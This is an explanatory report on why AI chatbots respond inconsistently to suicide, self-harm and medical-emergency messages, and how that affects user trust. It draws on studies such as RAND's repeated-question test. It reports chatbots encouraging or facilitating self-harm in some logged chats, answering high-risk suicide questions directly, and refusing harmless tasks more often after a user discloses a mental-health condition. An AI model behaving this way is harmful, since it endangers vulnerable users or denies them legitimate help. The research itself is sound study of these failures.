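# User trust and reliance when AI chatbots respond inconsistently to similar sensitive situations

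## How chatbots respond to sensitive situations, and why the responses vary

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text to predict which words come next. Their makers offer them as general assistants for work, study and everyday questions, but people also consult them about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, sudden chest pain or a frightening test result. A *sensitive situation* is a conversation like these, in which a poor response could harm the user.

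Chatbots vary a good deal in how they respond to sensitive situations. A message about feeling hopeless may get a hotline number, a refusal, a warm question about what happened or a page of information, and a nearly identical message may get a different response. Users learn from these responses what to expect, and some will act on that expectation when they are ill or frightened. Whether unpredictable responses reduce users' trust or teach them to be usefully cautious depends partly on why the responses vary.

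### The forms a response can take

The simplest form is a *direct response*, which gives the information the user asked for, such as how long a panic attack usually lasts. A chatbot can also respond with supportive talk. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to acknowledge the feelings of someone who writes about wanting to hurt themselves and to withhold instructions for doing so. Withholding instructions is a refusal, but a refusal can also be partial. The same post describes a training method under which the model may give a partial or general answer and leave out detail that could be unsafe.

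*Escalation* means any step that directs the user from the chatbot towards human or emergency help. Often it is only a sentence in the reply, as when ChatGPT points users in the United States to the 988 crisis line and users in Britain to Samaritans. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 840 short statements about mood and anxiety. When a statement implied suicidal thoughts, nearly every reply contained a referral, but the type varied by model. GPT-5-Mini always gave a helpline and rarely mentioned a mental health professional, while three smaller models mentioned professionals more often than helplines. Helpline details came on average two thirds of the way through the reply. Gemma-3-12B wrote an average of 885 words before the first helpline number, and a person in distress could easily stop reading before then.

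A *crisis banner* is a notice with hotline details that the product displays separately from the chatbot's written answer. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a detection system separate from Claude produces the banner. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes small notices that read "Help is available" or "Just checking in". OpenAI's health service, ChatGPT Health, also has a crisis banner. Gemini has two notices, according to *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026). One is for conversations that suggest a need for mental health information, and the other is for a possible suicide or self-harm crisis and gives one-touch access to a hotline. Once this second notice appears, the option to seek help stays in view for the rest of the conversation.

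A product can also switch the user to another model, which may be hard to notice. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the head of ChatGPT as saying that the system switches models message by message and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask.

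The strongest step is an alert to a person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how this works for adults who opt in:

- The user nominates a friend or relative, who has to accept.
- If automated monitoring picks up talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that an alert may follow.
- Trained staff then review the situation, with the aim of finishing within an hour.
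- If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, without any of the conversation.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts. However, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (updated October 2026) received no alerts when they openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen linked accounts.

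One message can trigger several of these responses at once, such as a supportive reply that ends with a hotline and has a banner above it. This overlap complicates the research. Benson and colleagues sent their statements directly to the models rather than through a consumer product, so their counts include written referrals but not banners or alerts.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of inconsistency

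*Trust* here means a user's belief that the chatbot will help in a situation where the user is uncertain and has something to lose. *Reliance* means what the user does with the chatbot's response, such as following it or returning for more. A user can have one without the other. For example, someone who doubts a chatbot may still follow its advice at three in the morning because nobody else is awake.

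*Trust calibration* is how closely a user's belief about a chatbot's reliability matches its actual reliability in a given kind of situation. If a chatbot explains sleep problems well nine times in ten but recognises the signs of an overdose only five times in ten, a user who expects it to be right nine times in ten about both has trust that is well calibrated for sleep but too high for overdoses. Poor calibration can lead to *overreliance*, which is following the chatbot when it is wrong, or *underreliance*, which is ignoring it when it is right.

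Unpredictable responses make calibration harder, and they come in two kinds. *Inconsistency across runs* means that a chatbot responds differently to the same message. For example, a user who writes "I don't see the point any more" might get a hotline number in one chat and a question about her week in another. *Inconsistency across wordings* means that a chatbot responds differently to messages that describe the same situation in different words or with irrelevant details changed. For example, it might urge a man to call an ambulance when he writes that his chest feels tight and his arm aches, but suggest stretching when he repeats the message and adds that he is at his sister's house.

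Researchers usually test for both with *vignettes*, short written cases that they compose and give to a chatbot. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone sends the same sentence twice, so the inconsistencies users notice probably come largely from differences in wording, combined with the effects of everything else they have told the chatbot.

### Why similar messages get different responses

Chatbot responses vary partly because language models choose words with some randomness. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and then selecting one at random according to those probabilities. According to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), a model should in theory always choose the most likely token when a setting called temperature is zero, while higher temperatures introduce chance. An early selection can determine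 the form of the whole response. Suppose that, after a sentence of sympathy, a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to continuing with "Are you safe" and 0.45 to "What has been". The first opening is likely to lead to a hotline number, and the second to a conversation about the user's week.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all randomness. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness that designers add deliberately from the randomness of the computing system, which persists without sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the second kind and found that token probabilities shift with the type of graphics processor and with the batch size, the number of requests processed together. Computers round their numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied,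 it can change which one is more probable.

A chatbot can give the same kind of help in different words. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how chatbots responded once a user with suicidal thoughts had turned down a suggestion to seek help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept referring the user to help more persistently than any other chatbot tested, yet no two of its 1,491 written replies in that phase of the test were identical. Models also differ in how much their answers vary by chance. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten runs per prompt on a task that didn't involve a distressed user, which was to predict how people had answered a survey. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one survey question and 0.77 on another, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and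 Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both.

**Sensitivity to wording.** Every word of a message affects the probabilities of the words in a chatbot's reply, including words that a doctor or counsellor would pass over. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested a model on fifty questions, each in an original version and in versions that stated a sexual or gender identity, with three runs of each. On one of the fifty, a question from a mother, the model responded to the version with an LGBTQIA+ identity with emotional support in all three runs, and gave no practical guidance unless she asked again. It did not do this with the original version. Such a difference was rare, but repeating either version on its own would not have revealed it, because the runs of each version agreed with one another.

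**Earlier conversation.** With each new message, the model also receives the conversation so far, including its own replies, which shape what it writes next. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) calls these replies "self-generated assistant history". Benson and colleagues tested the effect of a single earlier message by having the simulated user first describe coping reasonably well with an event and then disclose a symptom. Referrals fell significantly in six of the eight models. When the researchers instead told the models to play a fictional character, referral rates fell in all eight, and by more than half in most. OpenAI has acknowledged that long conversations can also weaken safeguards. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk and in 86% of longer conversations, but the two tests used different scenarios,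 so the figures are not directly comparable.

Chatbots with memory can also draw on earlier chats, including ones the user may have forgotten. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) based its test assistant on reverse-engineered accounts of commercial chatbots, which describe a lasting store of facts about the user and a short list of dated summaries of recent chats. The product adds this material to the text that the model reads with the new message. In the *Tailored to you* (2026) experiment, the model had hidden instructions to adapt its replies to a summary of past conversations and not to state directly that it had one. Two people who type the same words may therefore be giving the model quite different inputs.

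Even a little stored information about a user can change how a chatbot responds. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models tasks to carry out with software tools and put a short self-description of the user before each task. Adding the sentence "I have a mental health condition" tended to raise refusals further, even on harmless tasks. On the harmless tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.5% with no self-description, 50.7% with one, and 44.6% with the extra sentence. The effect of the disclosure was modest and was not reliable for every model.

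**Separate detectors with a cut-off.** Crisis banners usually depend on a classifier, which Anthropic describes as a small AI model that scans active conversations. The classifier looks for moments when further resources might help. A common design scores each message for risk and acts when the score reaches a cut-off. The scores below are invented to show the effects of any such rule.

| Message | Risk score | Banner if the cut-off is 0.70 | Banner if the cut-off is 0.60 |
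|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm done with everything" | 0.59 | No | No |
| "This deadline is killing me" | 0.61 | No | Yes |
| "I can't keep doing this" | 0.69 | No | Yes |
| "I can't keep doing this any more" | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |

With the cut-off at 0.70, one user sees a banner and another does not because their messages differ by two words, although the detector rates their risk almost equally. Lowering the cut-off to 0.60 treats those two users alike, but it also shows a crisis notice to someone complaining about work and separates messages that score 0.59 and 0.61. Any cut-off will treat some nearly equal scores differently. This inconsistency does not come from chance, since the detector may give the same message the same score every time and still lead to different responses when the wording changes.

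Companies set the threshold at which a classifier triggers a response. Anthropic would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who could use it, which argues for a low threshold. OpenAI wrote in a 2025 post that most failures of a different classifier, which blocks unsafe content, happened because it underestimated how severe the content was, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. Other product rules also cause responses to vary. Claude's banner does not reappear for about two hours after it is shown, so a user who sends the same sentence at nine o'clock and again at ten may see it only the first time. The rule is meant to avoid pestering people, but a user who does not know about it cannot tell whether the system has assessed the same message differently.

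**Model updates and switches.** A chatbot may also respond differently because it is running a different model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October 2025 led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's own standard for conversations about distress, so the same message could get a different, and probably better, answer in October than in September. The model can also change within a day. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, an automatic router chose a model for each request, the company kept retraining that router, and smaller models took over once a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* says that the company also re-routes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

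All these causes can affect the same reply, and nothing in the reply shows which ones did. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, says that products detect and respond to risk in different and "often opaque" ways. A user who was given a hotline number yesterday and a conversation today cannot tell whether chance, the phrasing, a stored memory or a new model made the difference, and so has little basis for predicting tomorrow's response.

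### How often two responses agree

A little arithmetic shows how much inconsistency a given amount of chance produces. Let a chatbot include a hotline number in its reply to a certain message with probability *p*, and assume that separate runs do not influence each other. Two runs both include the number with probability *p*², and both leave it out with probability (1−*p*)². The chance that they agree is the sum:

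agreement = *p*² + (1−*p*)²

At *p* = 0.5, agreement is 0.5, its lowest possible value. At *p* = 0.9, it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so a chatbot that gives the hotline nine times in ten still responds differently to two identical messages almost one time in five. Across ten runs, the chance that at least one reply lacks the hotline number is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With more than two forms of response, agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for a hotline, 0.3 for supportive talk and 0.1 for a refusal give an agreement of 0.46.

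Small tests can easily miss inconsistency. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of answers to health questions, ran each question three times for every model version and mode of access. If a feature has a 0.9 probability of appearing in each answer, it will appear in all three runs 73% of the time (0.9³), and the chatbot will look perfectly consistent.

High agreement between runs of the same wording does not guarantee agreement between different wordings of the same situation. Comparing two wordings with the formula requires a probability for each. Suppose a chatbot includes the hotline number with probability 0.9 for the first wording and 0.2 for the second. Two replies to the first wording agree with probability 0.82, and two replies to the second agree with probability 0.68. A reply to the first agrees with a reply to the second only when both include the number (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18)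 or both omit it (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), so the probability of agreement is 0.26.

Tian (2026), in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, found a gap of this kind in practice. The audit had seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, rate "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on eight attributes, such as creativity and trustworthiness. The prompts came in English and Chinese, in four templates, and most models answered each prompt eight times. Repeated answers agreed closely, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in answers that comes from differences between prompts rather than between repeats of the same prompt. The median across the seven models was 0.93, although two models scored only a little above 0.5.

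Wording affected the ratings far more than repetition did. Tian calculated the difference between each model's ratings of the human and the AI system on each attribute, then compared those differences across the four templates. On average, they correlated at only 0.53 between templates, compared with 0.98 between even-numbered and odd-numbered repeats. One template explains part of the gap, since its results agreed least with the others and it drew the most unusable answers, but no pair of templates correlated above 0.73.

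The task was not medical, nobody in it was in distress, and several of the models were small, so 0.53 is not an estimate of how chatbots behave in a crisis. The audit does show the risk of testing with only one template, because a researcher who repeated it eight times would have got stable results and could have wrongly assumed they would hold for other templates.

### Inconsistency and justified difference

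Chatbots should sometimes respond differently to the same question. Suppose two people ask how many painkillers they can safely take in a day. One has a headache, and the other wrote twenty minutes earlier that she wanted to die. A direct response suits the first person but could endanger the second. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the same argument about requests that look ordinary until one sees the earlier signs of distress. For rare, serious cases, the company has introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry such signs from one chat to the next for a limited time. By design, these notes make responses to the same message vary more.

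A difference in responses is reasonable when the detail that changed affects what the person needs. Having spoken of suicide matters to a question about pills, but being at one's sister's house doesn't matter to a question about chest pain. Many real cases are less clear. Benson and colleagues allow that the drop in referrals after a neutral first message may be reasonable, because a user who has just described coping well may need less outside help. They are also unsure what a model should do when someone discloses lasting sadness to a fantasy character, since the person may be serious or may be acting out a story. Anthropic likewise calls users' intentions "often genuinely ambiguous". Benson and colleagues point out that researchers and clinicians have no widely accepted standard for the right response. Evaluators can therefore disagree about whether a difference in responses shows inconsistency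 or good judgement.

A chatbot that adapts to the person has to judge correctly what that person needs. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a chatbot mistook a participant's discussion of how alcohol affects people as they age for a request for medical advice, and referred them to a doctor. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, concluded from its tests of Claude that a general assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer. If so, some of the variation that companies intend as sensitivity to context will in practice be mistakes about what users need.

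Records of real conversations alone cannot show how much of the variation is unjustified, because no two users are in the same position. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots in its logs discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of messages about suicide or self-harm, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. Some of the variation behind the first figure may reflect sensible responses to differences between users, but encouraging or facilitating self-harm is bad under any standard, and doing so consistently would be no better.

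Consistency can hide a failure. In the tests by Benson and colleagues, four of the eight models rarely gave a helpline across the whole set of symptoms, and hardly did so more often as the symptoms grew more severe. One of the four, Claude Haiku 4.5, did often give one when a statement implied suicidal thoughts. If a chatbot offered a helpline in only 2% of its replies to people who describe a plan to kill themselves, two of its replies would still agree 96% of the time by the formula above.

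## What theories of trust predict about an unpredictable adviser

Psychologists and engineers developed the main theories of trust by studying couples, pilots and industrial plant operators. None of these theories was about chatbots, but each makes predictions about a partner or machine that behaves inconsistently. Those predictions differ on points that matter to someone seeking help, such as whether an early disappointment does lasting harm to trust.

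### How predictability supports trust

In *Trust in close relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) surveyed established couples and divided trust into three parts. A York University summary of their questionnaire describes *predictability* as how consistently a partner has behaved in the past, *dependability* as the personal qualities that justify confidence in a partner when there is a risk of getting hurt, and *faith* as confidence that the partner will keep caring and responding in an uncertain future. They proposed that these develop in order, with a person first learning what the partner does, then forming a view of what the partner is like, and finally feeling secure about situations that have not yet arisen.

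On this account, erratic behaviour early on weakens the evidence for everything that follows, but once faith exists, it can help a person explain contradictions away. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel describes an experiment in which 82 couples discussed a difficult issue and then rated moments from a recording of the discussion. Beforehand, some recalled a time when their partner had responded to their needs, and others a time when their partner had let them down. High-trust couples reacted most positively after recalling a disappointment. Low-trust couples rated their partner's behaviour more negatively than any other group, whichever memory they had recalled. Rempel also calls the 1985 study "seriously under-powered", meaning it had too few participants for firm conclusions, so the proposed sequence is best treated as a hypothesis.

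Muir applied the sequence to machines in 1994. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reproduces her model, which combines the three levels with three expectations that people have of one another: that the natural and social order will persist, that others will be technically competent, and that others will put one's interests before their own when duty requires it (fiduciary responsibility). A chatbot that recognises an overdose on Monday but misses one on Tuesday can disappoint a user on competence. If it offers warm conversation one night and only a hotline number the next, the user may also start to doubt whether the company behind it cares about her, even if both responses were safe.

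Muir and Moray tested the model in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Their participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and chose between automatic and manual control of its pump. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. To the researchers' surprise, faith best predicted overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the sequence for couples.

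Later studies have mostly not supported this reversed order. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students and later with a group of engineering students, and also ran a driving-simulator study. In general, dependability predicted trust best from start to finish. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an open-research initiative, lists the published version of this work as a failed replication. All these samples were small, and a chatbot, unlike a pump, can write sympathetic sentences, so the order in which trust in a chatbot develops is an open question.

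### Which kinds of variation do most damage

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, combined this research with studies of trust between people. They treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance but does not determine it. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since operators who doubted their own ability were more likely to leave control to the machine.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the machine does, *process* is how it works, and *purpose* is why its designers made it. These roughly match predictability, dependability and faith, but Lee and See do not treat them as stages. People start with whichever kind of information they get first. A new chatbot user has no record of its performance but may have read its maker's description of what it is for, so her trust may begin with purpose.

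Trust based on one kind of information is more fragile than trust based on several. Someone who knows only a chatbot's performance cannot make sense of a contradiction, but knowing something about the process can help. For example, a user who knows about the two-hour pause between Claude's crisis banners will not take a missing banner as a new judgement about her safety.

Lee and See also report that, in the experiments they reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large but constant error, because operators could learn to work around the constant one. People even relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. By this reasoning, a chatbot that never gives a hotline number could keep more of its users' trust than one that gives it nine times in ten, if users know what to expect, though that trust would not make it safer. Jieun Lee's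 results again give reason to doubt this prediction, because the type of failure had relatively little effect on trust in the repeated plant experiments.

For Lee and See, appropriate trust requires resolution and specificity as well as good calibration. *Resolution* is how far trust changes when capability changes, and *specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A user who trusts a chatbot almost equally on sleep and on overdoses, although it is much better on sleep, has poor resolution. A user with functional specificity would trust it separately on each topic, and one with temporal specificity would adjust that trust after a model update. If responses vary with wording, users would need more specificity than anyone could reasonably have, because they would have to know which of two ordinary phrases brings help.

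If crisis banners appear erratically, a user may dismiss one that she needs or take false comfort when none appears. Lee and See describe a distinction between automation that signals danger and automation that signals safety. A crisis banner signals danger, but a user may also read its absence as a sign that her situation isn't serious.

Trust and use also affect each other. People who trust a machine use it and get more chances to see it work, while people who distrust it avoid it and learn nothing new about it. A small difference in initial trust can therefore grow into a large one. In Lee and See's account, trust falls after a temporary fault and then recovers as operators keep working with the machine. A plant operator in an experiment has to continue, but a chatbot user can leave after a fault and never return, so their trust may not recover in this way.

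### How one chatbot can teach opposite lessons

A simple model of learning shows how far apart users' expectations can drift. Suppose that a chatbot includes a hotline number in half of its replies to similar messages about suicidal thoughts, and that each reply is independent of the others. A new user has no prior view, so she treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a *uniform prior*). If she has had *n* such conversations and the number appeared in *s* of them, Bayes' rule gives the probability she should expect next time:

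expected probability = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Three appearances in three conversations give 4/5, or 0.8. Among 1,000 users who each have three conversations, the expected results are as follows.

| Conversations with the number | Users | Expected probability next time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 125 | 0.8 |
| 2 of 3 | 375 | 0.6 |
| 1 of 3 | 375 | 0.4 |
| 0 of 3 | 125 | 0.2 |

All 1,000 people used the same system and reasoned correctly from what they saw, yet 125 of them expect to get the number and another 125 expect not to. The average expectation is 0.5, which is the true rate, so a survey that reported only the average would make these users look perfectly calibrated even though none of them holds the right expectation.

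Whether a wrong expectation does harm depends on what is at stake. Let *B* be the benefit of relying on the chatbot when it responds well, *L* the loss when it responds badly, and zero the value of not relying on it. Relying pays on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which gives this rule:

rely if *p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) uses the same kind of standard to test whether language models rely sensibly on imperfect partners. A choice counts as calibrated if it has the lowest expected loss, so the same estimate of a partner's reliability can justify different actions when the stakes differ.

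If a bad response does three times as much harm as a good one does good (*L* = 3*B*), the threshold is 0.75. The 125 users who expect a good response with probability 0.8 will rely on the chatbot, but the true probability is 0.5, so they lose *B* on average each time they do (0.5*B* − 0.5 × 3*B* = −*B*). If the harm is only a third of the benefit (*L* = *B*/3), the threshold is 0.25 and everyone should rely on the chatbot, but the 125 users who put the probability at 0.2 will not.

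More experience helps as long as the replies are independent. After ten conversations, a user will expect the number with a probability above 0.75 only if they have seen it at least nine times, which will be true of only about 11 in 1,000 users. But few people have ten similar crises to learn from, and those who saw no number in their first three conversations may have stopped asking.

The formula gives equal weight to good and bad experiences, but people tend not to. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises earlier research as showing that a machine's failures affect trust much more strongly than its successes. If each missing number counts twice, the average expectation in the example falls from 0.5 to about 0.41. The 125 luckiest users, who are most at risk of relying too much, still expect 0.8 because they have had no failures to weigh.

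Now suppose that wording, rather than chance, decides the response. Half of the users habitually write about suicide openly and always get the number, while the other half hint at it and never do. The overall rate is still one half, but each user always sees the same response. Someone who writes openly will expect the number with probability 0.8 after three conversations, 0.92 after ten and 0.95 after twenty. She will get it as long as she writes openly, but not on the night she is too ashamed to write the word and only hints.

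If she is equally likely to write openly or to hint in a future crisis, the true probability is 0.5. Her expectation exceeds this by 0.3 after three conversations and by 0.45 after twenty, so experience has made her more confident and less well calibrated. She mistakenly treats twenty messages in one wording as twenty separate pieces of evidence about the chatbot. When wording alone determines the reply, they amount to a single observation, which gives an expectation of (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 0.67, below the 0.75 threshold. Real chatbots fall between the two versions of the example, because both chance and wording affect their replies.

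### Six predictions about users

The theories and the example suggest several ways people might react to an unpredictable chatbot. More than one of these reactions could occur, in different people or at different times.

Muir and Moray's experiments point to *loss of trust and abandonment*, because their operators used automation they trusted and took manual control from automation they distrusted. Lee and See add that trust tends to follow a machine's worst behaviour, so one alarming reply could outweigh many good ones. A fair test has to keep average quality constant. For example, two groups could each ask as many questions about sleep as about pain. One group would get helpful answers at random half the time, and the other would always get them about sleep and never about pain. Lower trust and fewer return visits in the random group would be evidence that unpredictability itself drives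 people away.

A better outcome would be *healthy caution*, in which users keep using the chatbot but check what it tells them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) list the consistency of automation among the factors that affect how closely people monitor it. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots who knew a display was not fully reliable divided their attention sensibly between it and the raw data. A fall in trust alone would not show this caution. For example, if people follow 80% of a chatbot's good advice and 60% of its bad advice before they see it contradict itself, then following 75% of the good and 30% of the bad afterwards would mean they had become more discerning, while following 50% and 30% would mean they had only become less trusting.

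The learning example predicts misplaced confidence among users who have had a lucky run or whose wording happens to work. Researchers cannot detect it from trust ratings, because justified confidence would produce the same ratings. They could instead ask people to predict how a chatbot will respond to a message worded in an unfamiliar way. If long-standing users are surer of their predictions than new users but no more accurate, they have gained confidence from experience without learning to predict the chatbot better.

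Users may also respond to inconsistency by asking repeatedly until they get the answer they want. Suppose a chatbot urges a man with chest pain to seek emergency care in 80% of its replies and reassures him in the other 20%. If he asks five times in separate chats, the chance of at least one reassuring reply is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. People may also repeat a question to check the chatbot. Lee and See mention that people sometimes explore a machine's behaviour to learn how it works, even when this somewhat reduces performance. Someone who wants reassurance would stop after a reassuring answer, whereas someone checking the chatbot would sometimes ask again.

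*Withholding of disclosures* resembles a behaviour described in the questionnaire that Rempel and his colleagues wrote for couples. The version on PsyToolkit, a website for psychological tests, includes the statement "I sometimes avoid my partner because he/she is unpredictable", which also mentions a fear of causing conflict. Chatbot users might instead fear a refusal or an alert to a parent. Rempel found that low-trust partners spoke fairly mildly to each other while privately making the most negative judgements, so an uneventful chat could also hide distrust.

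Chat records cannot show what a user left out, so researchers would need to compare them with a second source, such as a confidential questionnaire. To test whether unpredictability makes users withhold information, they could give two groups the same alerts and explain to only one group what triggers them. If the informed group disclosed more, uncertainty would be part of the reason users withhold information. If both groups withheld equally, the alerts themselves would be the more likely reason.

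*Stronger attachment through intermittent reward* is an idea from research on learning, not from any of the trust theories. An animal that gets food for only some of its lever presses will usually keep pressing for longer after the food stops than an animal that got food every time. By analogy, a user who gets warm replies only on some nights might come back more persistently than one who can count on them. This is a hypothesis when applied to chatbots, and confiding in a chatbot is very different from pressing a lever.

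Users might also persist simply because, after intermittent warmth, it takes longer to learn that the warm replies have ended. Three cold replies in a row would happen by chance only once in 8,000 attempts for someone used to warm replies 95% of the time, but once in eight for someone used to them half the time. The first user has clear evidence that something has changed, while the second has little reason to give up yet. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling users that the warm replies have ended. If those with a history of intermittent warmth still returned more often, slow learning would not explain it.

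### Where the theories conflict

The theories disagree about when inconsistency does most harm. If trust starts with predictability, as Rempel and his colleagues proposed, contradictory replies in the first week should prevent it from forming. Muir and Moray reverse the order, which suggests that early contradictions matter less and that the same replies would do more harm after months of use. As evidence for early harm, Lee and See report that when automation began with low reliability, trust and reliance stayed lower even after it improved. An experiment could place the same contradictory reply in either the first or the tenth conversation and compare how far trust falls.

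The theories also differ on whether high trust protects a relationship. Rempel's high-trust couples stayed calm about disappointments, but Lee and See cite research in which people who expected automation to be perfect stopped using it once they found that it was not. The two findings may concern different kinds of trust. Faith in a partner is about motives, and one mistake need not cast doubt on those, whereas any error disproves an expectation of perfect performance. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a caring companion might forgive a reply that would drive away a user who thinks of it as a medical reference. Lee and See note that automation has no intentions, but that people may attribute motives to machines that use speech.

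Rempel separates *low trust*, in which a person does not know what to expect, from *distrust*, in which a person confidently expects a bad outcome. An erratic chatbot should produce low trust, and a consistently unhelpful one should produce distrust. Surveys and experiments that use a single rating from "do not trust" to "trust completely" could give both users the same score, although the first may still hope for a good reply and the second no longer expects one.

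How far distrust spreads is harder to predict. In Muir and Moray's plant, distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. A chatbot's components are harder to tell apart, because its written replies and crisis banners appear on one screen under one name. A user who regards the chatbot as a single component should also trust its medication advice less after it handles a crisis badly. But if she regards crisis support as a separate component, she might stop confiding in the chatbot and still ask it about her prescriptions. Researchers could test which happens by measuring trust separately for each subject, before and after a bad response about one of them.

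## Repeated tests of chatbots on questions about suicide and self-harm

Several research teams have repeatedly sent chatbots the same questions about suicide and recorded how the responses differed. Almost all of these tests used scripted questions and no users, so they measure inconsistency but not trust or reliance. A chatbot usually responds to the same question in much the same way each time, but it may respond in the opposite way to another question that clinicians consider about equally risky. High-risk questions are a partial exception, because several consumer apps respond to them differently from one run to the next.

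### The RAND study

The best-known test is *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and ten colleagues. They wrote 30 questions about suicide statistics, suicide attempts and getting help. Thirteen psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated each question from 1 to 5 for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). Their average ratings put four questions at very low risk, five at low, ten at medium, five at high and six at very high.

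In October 2024, the researchers asked each of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro every question 100 times, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. They used cloud services rather than the consumer apps. Two team members coded each of the 9,000 replies as direct or nondirect. They counted refusals, deflections and generalities as nondirect.

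None of the models responded directly to any very-high-risk question. GPT-4o mini and Claude always responded directly to very-low-risk questions, while Gemini did so only 25% of the time. For high-risk questions, the direct response rates were 78% for GPT-4o mini, 69% for Claude and 20% for Gemini. GPT-4o mini responded directly to low-risk questions slightly less often (73%) than to high-risk ones, and when it declined, it consistently gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988.

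HealthDay reports that the odds of a direct response to low-, medium- or high-risk questions did not differ significantly from the odds for very-low-risk ones. Each level had few questions, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The models differed more clearly. Compared with GPT-4o mini, Claude had about twice the odds of a direct response, and Gemini had less than a tenth of the odds.

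### What the word "inconsistent" hid

Press accounts of the study emphasized inconsistency. Psychiatric News headlined its report *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025), and Ortutay (2025) wrote for the Associated Press that the chatbots replied inconsistently to less extreme prompts. The detailed figures suggest that the 78% does not mean ChatGPT refused any given high-risk question about one time in five, though a reader could easily take it that way.

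Five high-risk questions, run 100 times each, produced 500 replies per model. Gemini responded directly in 20% of these, or 100 replies. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* reports that all of Gemini's direct responses came from one question, so Gemini must have answered that question directly every time and the other four never. GPT-4o mini gave 390 direct responses to four of the questions, an average of 97.5 per 100 runs, and none to the fifth.

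By the agreement formula from the first section, two runs of the same high-risk question on GPT-4o mini would match about 96% of the time. Applying the formula to the pooled 78% would give 66%, which is far too low. For Claude, the same method gives agreement between 81% and 90%, compared with 57% from the pooled figure. In line with these estimates, the Associated Press story carried by This Is Tucson reported that ChatGPT "consistently" answered questions that McBain thought it should have treated as a red flag.

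So most of the variation in 2024 was between questions and between companies. The researchers noted that the chatbots sometimes gave contradictory answers to a repeated question, but two direct responses counted as the same even if they contradicted each other.

### The 2026 repeat by the RAND team

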